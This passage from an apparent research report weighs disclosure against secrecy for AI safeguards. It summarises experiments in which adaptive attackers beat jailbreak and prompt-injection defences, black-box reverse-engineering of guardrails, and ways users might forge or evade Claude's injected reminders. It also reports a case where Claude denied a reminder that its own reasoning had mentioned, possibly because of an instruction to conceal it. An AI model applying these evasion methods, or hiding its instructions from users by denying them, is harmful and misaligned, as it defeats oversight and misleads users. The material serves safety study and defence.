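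The model may also overstate how useful openness is against jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one that works and there may be a great many. Park and Park do allow for several flaws in a system, and treat a long search as a series of contests in which the system becomes less rewarding as people find its flaws. But if the supply of jailbreaks never runs low, a good searcher who reports one takes very little away from an attacker. Universal jailbreaks may fit the model better, because they are harder to find and reporting one could help a company block a whole approach.

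The proof also requires that some good searchers, however few, can examine open systems without effort or expense. If examining them takes everyone even a little of either, then in a very large crowd only the most motivated people will search any system, and open and closed systems may attract the same mix of searchers. Park and Park expect their result to hold despite small burdens of this kind when the number of searchers is realistic. Jailbreaks probably meet the proof's requirement anyway, since an ordinary user can come across one by accident.

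A more serious difficulty is that good and bad searchers may not face the same obstacles. Rules against testing, for example, probably deter researchers who work under their own names more than they deter attackers. A company that publishes its classifier's design but keeps such rules may save attackers more effort than it saves researchers. Such a system is only partly open in Park and Park's sense, and their theorem does not imply that it is safer than a closed one.

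A company can also reduce costs for only the good searchers. Suppose the good searcher gets free access to the closed system in the version of the example where people can examine both systems. The good searcher will now examine it, and a cost above 2 will keep the bad searcher out. This is better for security than opening the system to everyone. OpenAI did something similar when it gave the UK's AI Security Institute special access to the safeguards of GPT-5.6, although one institute can't replace many independent searchers.

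Rewards may also differ from those in the model. If the good searcher in the original example valued a find at 4 and the bad one at 1, the good searcher, rather than the bad one, would find the closed system's flaw. A large enough bounty might have this effect on jailbreaks, at least where attackers have little to gain. Someone who wants one forbidden answer may not put in weeks of work to get it. But a group trying to build a weapon might value a jailbreak far more than any company would pay for one, and the second part of the theorem depends on such highly motivated searchers.

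Finally, the model has no defender who watches the searchers. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) had already used game theory to question Kerckhoffs's principle, although Park and Park describe their models as the first game-theoretic analysis of security by obscurity. Pavlovic objected that standard security models let attackers probe a system while the system learns nothing about them. He argued that attackers who get inside must hide every sign of what they are doing, because the defender needs to spot only one. His paper outlines an approach and doesn't prove that closed systems are safer, but the approach fits hosted AI quite well. In Park and Park's terms, a provider that recognises suspicious probing adds a cost that falls mainly on bad searchers.

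### Whether anyone can fix the flaw

Much of the disagreement about openness in AI is over how easily people can fix the flaws that others find. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Researchers who published similar models also borrowed from computer security, arguing that attackers could build their own and that defenders needed models to study. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that these arguments might not apply to AI.

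Like Swire, they asked how much a disclosure helps each side. It helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders when a good remedy exists and they can spread it cheaply. Software flaws usually meet this second condition because developers can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Defenders benefit less from disclosures about mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

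Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be more like the locks. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research that carries a risk of misuse would harm security more than help it.

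The argument applies only partly to jailbreaks, because it mainly concerns weaknesses in society, not in the safeguards around a model. Under its framework, hosted safeguards do well on how easily a remedy spreads, since that takes a single update, but badly on whether a remedy is available.

One of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples is more directly relevant to classifiers. Researchers built a model called Grover that could both write and detect fake news. When they removed the fake articles that the detector caught most easily, it had more trouble with the rest until they trained it on many new examples. Attackers with their own copy of a detector could filter their work in the same way, and Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. They also pointed out that large technology companies have plenty of AI researchers and might discover a useful defence without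 outside help. In that case, attackers would learn more from publication than defenders would.

The harm a flaw can cause also affects how freely people should look for it. In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, the same blogger, jefftk (2023), drew on experience in both fields to compare their habits. Computer security researchers try to break new systems and often publish full details after about 90 days, but he thought this would be bad practice in biosecurity. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon falls under both fields. The company can update its classifier but can't take back instructions that someone has already copied.

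### When outside scrutiny improves security

Whether an open system is safer than a closed one depends partly on who finds a flaw first and whether anyone can fix it. Suppose a good searcher is first to find the open system's flaw with probability g, and the report then leads to an effective fix with probability f. If attackers exploit every flaw that remains, the open system escapes attack with probability g × f. Let e be the probability that the system would escape attack if it were closed, perhaps because no attacker would ever find the flaw. The open system is safer when g × f is greater than e.

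If g is 0.8 and nine reports in ten lead to an effective fix (f = 0.9), g × f is 0.72, so secrecy would have to prevent attacks more than 72 per cent of the time to do better. If only one report in ten leads to an effective fix, g × f is 0.08, and secrecy would have to prevent attacks only more than 8 per cent of the time. An effective fix for a jailbreak has to stop the similar prompts that an attacker would try next, so f may be much lower than the share of reports that a company acts on.

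A company can affect all three numbers. Permission to test, bounties and good documentation bring in more well-meaning searchers and raise g. Channels for reporting jailbreaks and enough staff to act on the reports raise f, though only as far as a fix is technically possible. Close monitoring of accounts may raise e, but e will still be low if attackers can keep testing a safeguard until they get through. It therefore makes sense to set up reporting and repair before publishing designs. The answer may also differ from flaw to flaw. A programming error that lets some messages skip the classifier is usually easy to fix once someone reports it, so outside scrutiny is likely to help. A weakness shared by thousands of differently worded prompts may remain after many reports, so making it easier to find could help attackers more than defenders.

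## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the safeguard

Researchers have to attack a particular AI safeguard to measure how many attacks it lets through, because neither cryptography nor game theory can predict the number. Many have tested their safeguards against fixed lists of known attacks, and the safeguards stopped nearly all of them. Safeguards usually stop a much smaller share when attackers can see an attempt fail and then try something else.

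Attackers can adapt by learning from their own failed attempts, or they can benefit from disclosure, when someone else, such as the provider or a leaker, reveals how the safeguard works. Many experiments change both at once, which makes it hard to tell how much harm disclosure does. Suppose a safeguard stops 95 of 100 known attacks, 40 of 100 when attackers can keep trying, and 30 of 100 when they have also read its design. Adaptation then accounts for 55 of the 65 extra successes and disclosure for 10. Someone who saw only the first and last results might blame the whole drop on disclosure.

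### Twelve safeguards under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked twelve recent safeguards, adapting their methods to each one. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). Their designers originally reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them.

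Three of the twelve add text to what the model reads, much as an injected reminder does. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording automatically optimised to prevent harmful replies. Another three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks in the hope that it will also resist new ones. Four more (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters, which are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text.

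The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on keeping something secret from attackers. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an AI assistant twice and replaces the user's request with a hidden, harmless one the second time. If the assistant tries to take the same action in both runs, such as sending the same email, the instruction probably came from an attacker, not the user.

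Nasr and colleagues distinguished white-box attackers, who can see the model's internals, from two kinds of black-box attacker: those who see only the model's finished replies and those who also see the probabilities it gave to possible words. The researchers assumed that all three kinds had a lot of computing power. White-box access made little difference in the one case where they used it. Against RPO, an attack that used the model's internals succeeded 96 per cent of the time, and an attack without them succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

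The automated attackers all worked by trying an input, getting a score and looking for one that scored better. Some also got the methods section of the paper that introduced the safeguard. Those attacking filters could see whether the filter had flagged their text and with what confidence.

Attackers who adapted to the safeguards beat most of them almost completely. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case. Attackers succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96 per cent of the time, compared with the 2 per cent its designers had reported. Data Sentinel, a detector, was measured differently because the attackers were trying to make a model do the wrong task, such as looking for spam when the user had asked about the mood of a text. They bypassed the detector every time, and the model did the wrong task with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

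Nasr and colleagues tested most of the prompt-injection safeguards on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI assistants. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded. The fixed attack is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attacker had up to 800 attempts at each task.

| Safeguard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
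|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 per cent. Many successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so a stricter filter would have flagged even more legitimate text.

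GPT-5 Mini held up better, and some of the safeguards seem to have helped it. Spotlighting, for example, cut the adaptive attacker's success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues concluded that prompting safeguards do not make a model more robust, which fits their results for Gemini better than those for GPT-5 Mini. They also warned that the automated search's results varied a lot between runs, and they expected a search with a larger budget to succeed against GPT-5 Mini as well.

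The attackers rarely needed their full budget. Successful attacks on a protected Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 14 to 46 attempts, depending on the safeguard. For GPT-5 Mini, the median was 38 to 110.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and safeguard. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the automated search succeeded on 69 per cent and the best individual who tried all 29 on 75 per cent. Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

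Most individual submissions still failed. No more than 2.4 per cent of those against MELON succeeded on any model. A company that looked only at the share of attacks blocked might have thought MELON was working very well, even though people had found ways past it. Success rates per submission are also a poor way to compare safeguards. Participants earned more for shorter attacks, so many kept submitting improved versions of attacks that already worked. This may be why attacks on some models succeeded more often with a safeguard than without one.

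These results don't show that every safeguard fails. Most of the twelve were research designs or small classifiers, which Nasr and colleagues mainly tested one at a time, and nobody banned the attackers' accounts. (A later section covers the long campaigns against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.) Nasr and colleagues also left out assistants that plan all their actions before they read any untrusted material. Planted instructions can't change a finished plan, so the attacks could not have succeeded on most of the chosen tasks. This protection works even if attackers know the design, but it doesn't suit jobs in which the assistant has to read something, such as an email, before it can decide what to do next.

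### Why fixed tests mislead

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says later tests exposed flaws in most of the safeguards that earlier machine-learning researchers had proposed, often using standard attacks that already existed when the designers published their work. It warns that research on language models could repeat this pattern, and mentions improvised safeguards that relied on obscurity and proved ineffective.

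Testing a safeguard against a list of known attacks can overstate its strength. Its designers have often seen those attacks, or similar ones, and may have trained the safeguard on them, so a high score may mean only that it recognises old attacks. In most areas of machine learning, a system that does well on familiar cases is still useful because later cases will be broadly similar, but attackers look for cases that are different. Nasr and colleagues found that safeguards with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

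The model may also resist old attacks on its own. The fixed attack in AgentDojo never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no safeguard, so a safeguard that did nothing would still have got a perfect score on this test.

A safeguard can also score well by stopping the assistant from doing almost anything, but few companies could use such an assistant. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 arrangements of one to four safeguards for AI assistants. One arrangement of four blocked every fixed attack, but the assistant completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks because the safeguards interfered with one another. In one case, an added marker made a file's identification number unrecognisable, so the assistant couldn't find the file.

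Nasr and colleagues wanted researchers to test safeguards against attackers who know the design and have plenty of computing power. They cited Kerckhoffs, since a test result that depends on attackers' ignorance stops holding once they learn how the safeguard works. They also argued that a safeguard that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors lacks the kind of security a good cipher has.

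They therefore advised companies to give human testers the details of every safeguard in a system. A company can do this privately, without publishing the details. It can test how strong a safeguard is by assuming that attackers know how it works, and decide separately whether to inform real attackers.

Nearly every current safeguard fails against an attacker with no practical limits, so a company choosing between two filters may learn more from how many attempts each one withstands, or how much skill it takes to beat, than from whether it can be beaten. Nasr and colleagues accepted that filters can stop some unsophisticated attackers and are worth having as one part of a larger system. They also pointed out that no experiment can prove a safeguard robust, because researchers can only try as hard as possible to break it and report that they failed.

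### What attackers learn by trying

Nasr and colleagues mostly gave their automated attackers both feedback and information about the safeguard. The effect of feedback alone is easier to see in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), where attackers had to learn almost everything from the replies they received. The researchers set AI models against each other in 21 scenarios. The defending model had to protect a password in one scenario and avoid accepting a change made on false authority in another.

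The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and had access to its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defending model received each attempt as a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. Each pairing had five contests in every scenario, for a total of 945.

In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Claude or GPT-5.4 and succeeded against Gemini in 1 per cent of contests. By the fifteenth round, they had beaten Claude in 7.9 per cent of contests, GPT-5.4 in 9.5 per cent and Gemini in 16.8 per cent. (Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher figures, 8.3 to 19.0 per cent, in the abstract they submitted to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.) The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so 15 rounds may have been too few to show how high they would go.

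An attacker with 15 attempts might do better than one with a single attempt just by luck. Jain and colleagues checked this in three of the scenarios by giving every attacker 15 attempts but letting only some remember their earlier attempts. Attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none of 36. The attackers' success therefore depended on what they had learned.

Much of what the attackers learned was specific to one model. Jain and colleagues recorded 62 successful series of attempts and replayed them against all three models. The replays worked in 67 per cent of trials against the model the attacker had originally faced, but only 12 per cent against the others. This is another reason to distrust fixed tests, because attacks that researchers collected from one model will often fail on another, even if an attacker who started afresh could beat it.

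The models also had very different weaknesses, which their average scores did not show. In a larger follow-up, attackers got the password from Claude in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 of 60 for GPT-5.4 and 3 of 60 for Gemini. Gemini accepted the false authority in 26 of 60 contests, while Claude never did and GPT-5.4 did once. An attacker who can keep trying may find a model's particular weakness without being told about it.

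Jain and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard that resembles an injected reminder, a paragraph telling the defending model to trust its main instructions over later text that contradicted them. Across six scenarios, it reduced attackers' success rate from 41 to 26 per cent. It stopped the attacks in two scenarios that involved false authority, where attackers had won 13 and 10 of 45 contests. Attackers got the password in 18 of 45 contests with or without the paragraph. Added text can help against an attacker who adapts, at least over 15 rounds and when it addresses the weakness being exploited. Jain and colleagues did not compare attackers who had read the paragraph with attackers who had not.

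The experiment was also limited because most individual comparisons were based on a few contests, and the models produced text without using real tools. The attacking models sometimes refused to attack, so a determined person might have done better.

Attackers may need very little feedback. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that an automated attacker could defeat leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI by seeing only whether each message was blocked, although the Institute used accounts exempt from bans. Providers can look for such probing across many requests, but *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that at least one way of doing so has weaknesses that capable attackers would probably discover for themselves.

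The human competition that Nasr and colleagues ran also suggests that attackers can beat safeguards without being told about them. The organisers hid the names of the models and did not tell participants that safeguards might be present, yet participants beat every safeguard. They could, however, learn from watching the assistant's reasoning and actions as it worked.

Defenders can also learn from attacks. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defending model had no memory of earlier attempts, but only 17 of 54 when it did. In the second case, the attackers had instructions written for a defender without memory. With instructions suited to a defender with memory, they won 8 of 54. A chat service that lets users start a new conversation after every refusal loses this advantage unless it tracks users in some other way.

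*What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports on players of an online game who write safeguards and attack one another's. After a successful attack, 32 per cent of victims deployed a revised safeguard within an hour. Among victims who revised theirs within a week and faced the same family of attacks again, the attackers' success rate fell from 54 to 24 per cent. The attackers' success rate against other players barely changed over the same periods, from 30 to 28 per cent, so the revisions probably caused most of the drop. But players chose whether to revise their safeguards, and those who did may have been more skilled or careful than those who didn't.

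### What attackers gain from being told

Few researchers have changed only what attackers know about a safeguard. Nasr and colleagues did so for one safeguard, MELON, because it depends on a hidden request. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded in 23 per cent of tasks. An adaptive attacker who had not been told about MELON succeeded in 76 per cent, an increase of 53 percentage points. Knowing MELON's paper and code added another 19 points, bringing the success rate to 95 per cent.

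Disclosure looks more damaging when measured against the protection that remained after the attacker adapted. Without a safeguard, the adaptive attacker succeeded every time. MELON stopped 24 per cent of attacks by the uninformed attacker but only 5 per cent by the informed one, so disclosure removed about four-fifths of the remaining protection. The comparison covers a single model and a safeguard that was unusually dependent on secrecy, so it probably applies better to similar designs than to safeguards in general.

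Data Sentinel's secret word is more like a key, because the provider can change it at any time. Attackers still defeated the safeguard by finding inputs that misled the model while letting it repeat the word. They had some help from the scoring system, which took the secret word into account. As with the cipher that Kerckhoffs solved by hand, they did not need to guess the secret.

Chen and colleagues compared fixed attacks with attacks tailored by someone who knew which safeguards an assistant used and in what order. They tested three combinations of safeguards, with 100 tailored attacks on each. The fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

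| Combination | Fixed attacks | Tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks outside text and limits the available tools | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| Checks proposed actions and removes commands from outside text | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| Four safeguards together | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Knowledge and tailoring changed together, so we can't separate their effects on the rise from almost nothing to around 10 per cent. The last column is more informative about disclosure. Even when the attacker knew the whole arrangement, the safeguards prevented between about two-fifths and three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, so they were still useful, though no longer near-perfect.

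Chen and colleagues also gave an automated attacker with the same knowledge up to five attempts at each task. It beat each of the three combinations on only one task, out of ten tasks for two combinations and eight for the third. But five attempts is far fewer than the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

The closest thing to a direct test of disclosure comes from the ride-hailing company Uber. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that each do a particular job, such as helping customers book a trip. A classifier checks every message against a written list of requests the agent may handle, and blocks messages that don't fit. It checks the agent's replies in a similar way. On a fixed test of 2,000 messages, the best version blocked 97 per cent of hostile messages and wrongly blocked 3.6 per cent of legitimate ones.

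Pal and colleagues then asked six AI models to attack the safeguard: Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Luna and GPT-5.5. The attackers could try again if their first attempt failed. They had one of three levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Share of attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| The general architecture | Over 90% |
| The exact model behind the classifier and the structure of its prompt | Over 90% |
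| The list of allowed requests, word for word | Over 85% for the most capable attacker |

The word-for-word list helped attackers most. Once they knew the safeguard was there, learning exactly which model it used gave them no further advantage. This suggests that disclosing the name of a classifier's model may give attackers little they can use, while disclosing the text the classifier works from shows them what a harmful request has to resemble.

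Even so, a safeguard that blocks more than 85 per cent of attacks when attackers have its list does not depend mainly on secrecy. This may be because an attacker who knows what an agent is allowed to do still has to disguise a forbidden request as an allowed one. Pal and colleagues also tried a version that had only a list of forbidden requests, and it did worse even on the fixed test, where it missed 13 per cent of hostile messages. They did not give that list to attackers, but an attacker who had it could look for harmful requests that it leaves out.

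The figures are limited evidence, because Pal and colleagues describe the experiment in one paragraph of an appendix and do not say how many attacks they ran. "Over 85%" and "over 90%" are lower limits, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than five points. All the attackers knew at least the general architecture, so the experiment can't show how much a company would gain by hiding the safeguard entirely.

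The attacking models also refused to write between 17 and 71 per cent of their first-turn attacks, because their developers had trained them not to write such things. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their tests by using an attacking model without safety training. A model that did not refuse might have got more attacks through Uber's safeguard at every level of knowledge, and might also have made better use of the list.

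A general-purpose chatbot can't rely on a list of allowed requests, so knowing its rules might help an attacker more than knowing the list did with Uber's agents.

Pal and colleagues thought attackers were unlikely to get the list in practice. A leak does seem unlikely, because the classifier can answer only "allow" or "block", so users can't get it to recite its instructions as they sometimes can with a chatbot. But attackers may be able to work out a safeguard's rules without a leak. In Yao, Xia and colleagues' *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (2025), an automated system that had access only to the outputs of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 approximated their hidden safeguards with a rule-matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees.

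Pal and colleagues published the lists they used for their test agents so that others could build a comparable classifier. They withheld the exact prompt of the version Uber uses, citing security risks and commercial confidentiality. In their experiment, they found that a prompt's exact wording can help attackers but a description of its structure adds little, which gives some support to keeping parts of a prompt private.

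An attacker may gain more from knowing which model will answer a request than from knowing which model runs the classifier. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied how often models recognise planted instructions. An attacker that knew it was facing GPT-5.4 could tailor its approach, which lowered GPT-5.4's recognition rate by 19.6 percentage points. They saw no such drop in the other models, whose rates had little room to fall. Because this information concerns the model and not its safeguards, the result bears only indirectly on whether companies should disclose how their safeguards work. It does mean that an attacker could occasionally benefit from the label Claude users see after a reroute, which names the model that wrote the reply.

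Other researchers have recognised the need for such comparisons but haven't made them. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a safeguard against jailbreaks, distinguishes attackers who don't know a safeguard exists, those who know only that it exists and those who know its exact rule. Its experiments cover only the first group, and it doesn't claim that the safeguard withstands attackers who know the rule. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which studies how easily attackers can fool AI models that grade other models' work, also leaves attackers with full knowledge of a safeguard to future research.

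A better experiment would randomly assign attackers different levels of knowledge, including none, and have them all attack the same safeguard with the same feedback and number of attempts. If informed attackers succeeded 15 per cent of the time and uninformed ones 10 per cent, researchers would need about 700 attacks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Human attackers would make the experiment more realistic but more expensive, and they could take part only once, because they cannot be made to forget how the safeguard works.

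## Injected reminders that users read in Claude's reasoning

Ordinary users often learn how a safeguard works by accident, whereas attackers set out to. Some Claude users opened the model's reasoning trace and found instructions that seemed to come from an injected reminder. Their accounts and the prompts Anthropic publishes give a fairly detailed picture of a safeguard that users have partly seen.

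### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's apps, including old versions, so anyone can check what has changed. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 dated 16 April 2026 lists six reminders that Claude may receive after a classifier fires or for some other reason: system_warning, cyber_warning, long_conversation_reminder, ethics_reminder, image_reminder and ip_reminder.

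The list has not changed since. The same six names appear in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 24 July, and in the version of that prompt that Anthropic published on 9 November. (Some of these pages have foreign titles because Anthropic translates its documentation site, but the prompts themselves are in English.)

Anthropic explains only the long-conversation reminder. It appends this reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions as a conversation grows, and Claude should follow it when relevant and otherwise carry on normally. Readers have to guess the purpose of the other five from their names. The cyber warning presumably concerns hacking and the IP reminder intellectual property, but the name "system warning" is too general to guess from. The prompts don't include the text of any reminder, the length at which a conversation counts as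 long or the score at which a classifier fires. Users can therefore learn from the prompts that the reminders exist and roughly what some of them are for, but they need another source to find out what a reminder contains or whether one has just arrived.

Willison points out that Anthropic also doesn't release the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, its assistant for office work. He keeps a public record of the prompts it does release, and a program checks for changes daily.

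Anthropic doesn't seem to mind people extracting system prompts. In July 2026, it described which cybersecurity jailbreaks it worries about and left out techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt. It wrote that "we do not intend to prevent these types of interactions" and noted that it publishes the prompts itself. The remark doesn't mention reminders, so Anthropic may still want to keep their wording private.

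A company that takes this view needs a system prompt that still works after people have read it. There is some evidence that Claude's does. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the models had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic publishes the system prompt used on Claude's website, and said that updates to it had largely dealt with these problems.

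Willison also ran a small test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) tells Claude not to draw copyrighted characters, and gives an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Willison copied the parent's request. Claude recognised the video-game character Sonic, declined to draw him and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead, almost word for word as in the example. This was a single attempt by someone who didn't particularly want a picture of Sonic, so the rule might do worse against a determined user. Still, Claude followed the instruction even though Willison had read it. It may well do the same with reminders that users have read, since those also reach it as text.

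### The long-conversation reminder

Users know the most about the long-conversation reminder because its text has appeared in Claude's reasoning. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes passages that tell Claude to skip flattery, assess people's theories critically instead of automatically agreeing, and give honest feedback even when it is unwelcome. Another quoted passage tells Claude to avoid reinforcing a user's beliefs if it notices signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality.

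Anthropic's published prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 contain nearly the same sentence about mental health as the passage Fitzgerald read, with the same list of symptoms. This suggests that the wording was Anthropic's, and it fits Anthropic's explanation that the reminder helps Claude keep its instructions. But Claude could have repeated the passage from the system prompt rather than from a reminder. Either way, hiding this part of the reminder would now protect very little, because nearly the same text is already public.

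Fitzgerald thinks that reading such instructions harms people. He compares it to sitting in a restaurant and hearing the manager tell the waiter, over an intercom, to stop being friendly to you and watch you for signs of trouble. He quotes an unnamed user whose long conversations with Claude all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. He also complains that the reminder appears regardless of the topic. It appeared several times while he worked on the article, including just after he had discussed the damage he thought it did.

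The article is an opinion piece, and its claims about psychological harm go well beyond its evidence. But the reactions it describes are plausible, and they have different causes. Some people dislike Claude's cooler tone, some dislike reading the instructions behind it, and some think a long conversation is a poor reason for suspicion. Hiding the reminder would help only with the second complaint. Claude's tone would still change partway through a conversation, and users would have less idea why.

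Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to run its safety measures invisibly, but he also wants it to tell users what will change and why, and to ask for their consent. Anthropic could do both if it explained the reminder in advance and then kept it out of sight during the conversation. Its published prompts already partly do this, although few users are likely to read them.

The complaints suggest, if anything, that the reminder still affected Claude after users had read it. Someone who is annoyed that Claude no longer praises their ideas is describing what the reminder was supposed to do.

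A person who is losing touch with reality benefits from Claude's scepticism only if they keep talking to Claude and take its doubts seriously. According to Fitzgerald, people who see an injected reminder in Claude's reasoning often end the conversation or look for another service. If he is right, a reminder could change Claude's replies as intended and still fail to help some of the people it was for.

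Anthropic now addresses some of these problems in its prompts. It tells Claude that reasonable disagreement with a user is not a sign of detachment from reality. In the prompts for Fable 5 and Opus 5, it also tells Claude to raise any concerns kindly and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation". This might prevent some of the long discussions about reminders, though Anthropic doesn't give that as the reason.

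### An ethics reminder that Claude denied

In May 2026, usize, a tester who works on software that sits between users and AI models, tried to trigger a reminder in Claude Opus 4.7 (*The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*, 2026). usize sent "How are you?" with the letters reversed, hoping that such odd text would set off an automated check. Claude wrote in its reasoning trace that the ethics reminder "seems to have triggered automatically", although the message was harmless. When usize mentioned the reminder in the next message, Claude replied that there was no such reminder. The same thing happened in another session.

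usize then showed Claude a screenshot of its own reasoning. Claude replied "Ah, got me!" and began to discuss its system prompt, but also hinted that the reminder might have been a hallucination. After usize asked for the exact text, Claude's reasoning indicated that the reminder included an instruction not to make users aware of it. usize pointed out that Claude had leaked part of the reminder, and the chat ended. From then on, similar tests on the account went to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

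There are at least three explanations for this. One is confabulation, in which a model gives a plausible but false account without intending to deceive. The other two assume that the reminder was real.

| Explanation | Did Anthropic send a reminder? | Why did Claude deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | No | The reasoning trace was wrong, and no reminder had arrived |
| Concealment | Yes | Claude was following an instruction to hide it |
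| Lost context | Yes | Anthropic had removed the reminder by the next message, so Claude could no longer see it |

usize takes confabulation seriously but gives several reasons for doubting it. The reasoning trace mentioned the reminder before usize had asked about one. When challenged, Claude tried to take the story back instead of adding to it. The end of the chat and the switch to another model also looked like the work of Anthropic's systems, since a model can't bring about such things just by making up a story.

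The first reason is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic's April prompt for Opus 4.7 had already told Claude the name "ethics_reminder" and that a classifier might trigger one. Claude could therefore have wrongly guessed that a strange message had set off a reminder. It would have had this information in every session, which could also explain why usize kept getting the same result.

The other reasons are also open to doubt. The model may have ended the conversation itself, since some Claude models can do so, and Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) confirms this for Fable 5. Anthropic's systems might also have reacted to the repeated strange messages and requests for hidden text, whether or not an ethics reminder was involved. The instruction to keep the reminder from users came up only after usize had asked for the reminder's contents, and a model might invent contents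 when asked for them.

The published prompt is consistent with a real reminder as well as with confabulation. usize wondered whether ethics reminders existed, and the prompt shows that they do. A message in reversed letters might well trigger one, since people sometimes disguise harmful requests in similar ways. usize also suspected that a reminder might last for only one message. In that case, Claude's denial would be false but sincere, and nobody would have told it to hide anything.

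*The first rule of ethics reminders*, a version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the work as exploratory, with several sessions on one user account and no controlled replication. The two posts report the same tests, so they count as a single case. They show that Claude's reasoning and its reply can contradict each other about a safeguard, but they can't show which was right.

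usize did attempt a control by asking about a "reversed text reminder", which almost certainly doesn't exist. If Claude had described that one just as confidently, confabulation would have looked more likely. But the account's messages were by then going to Sonnet 4, so the test gave no answer. (usize also let Claude read a draft of the post, after which its reasoning again treated the ethics reminder as real. This proves little, because the draft had just told Claude about it.)

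Another control would use Claude's API, which lets developers connect their own programs to the model without Anthropic's app prompts. A tester could send the reversed greeting many times, with and without the paragraph that names the six reminders. If Claude mentioned an ethics reminder only when the paragraph was present, it probably got the idea from the paragraph. Anthropic could answer the question more directly by checking what it sent to Claude in usize's conversations.

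### What a user can do with the knowledge

Anthropic's published prompts include no figures on whether reminders make Claude's replies safer. Neither Fitzgerald nor usize tested this or compared users who had read a reminder with users who hadn't. The nearest evidence comes from contests run by Jain and colleagues, in which a paragraph of added text helped the defending models, but they didn't test the effect of disclosing it. Any estimate of how much disclosure weakens a reminder must therefore rest on reasoning about how reminders work. A user who knows about one could try to forge it, argue against it or reword a message to avoid triggering it.

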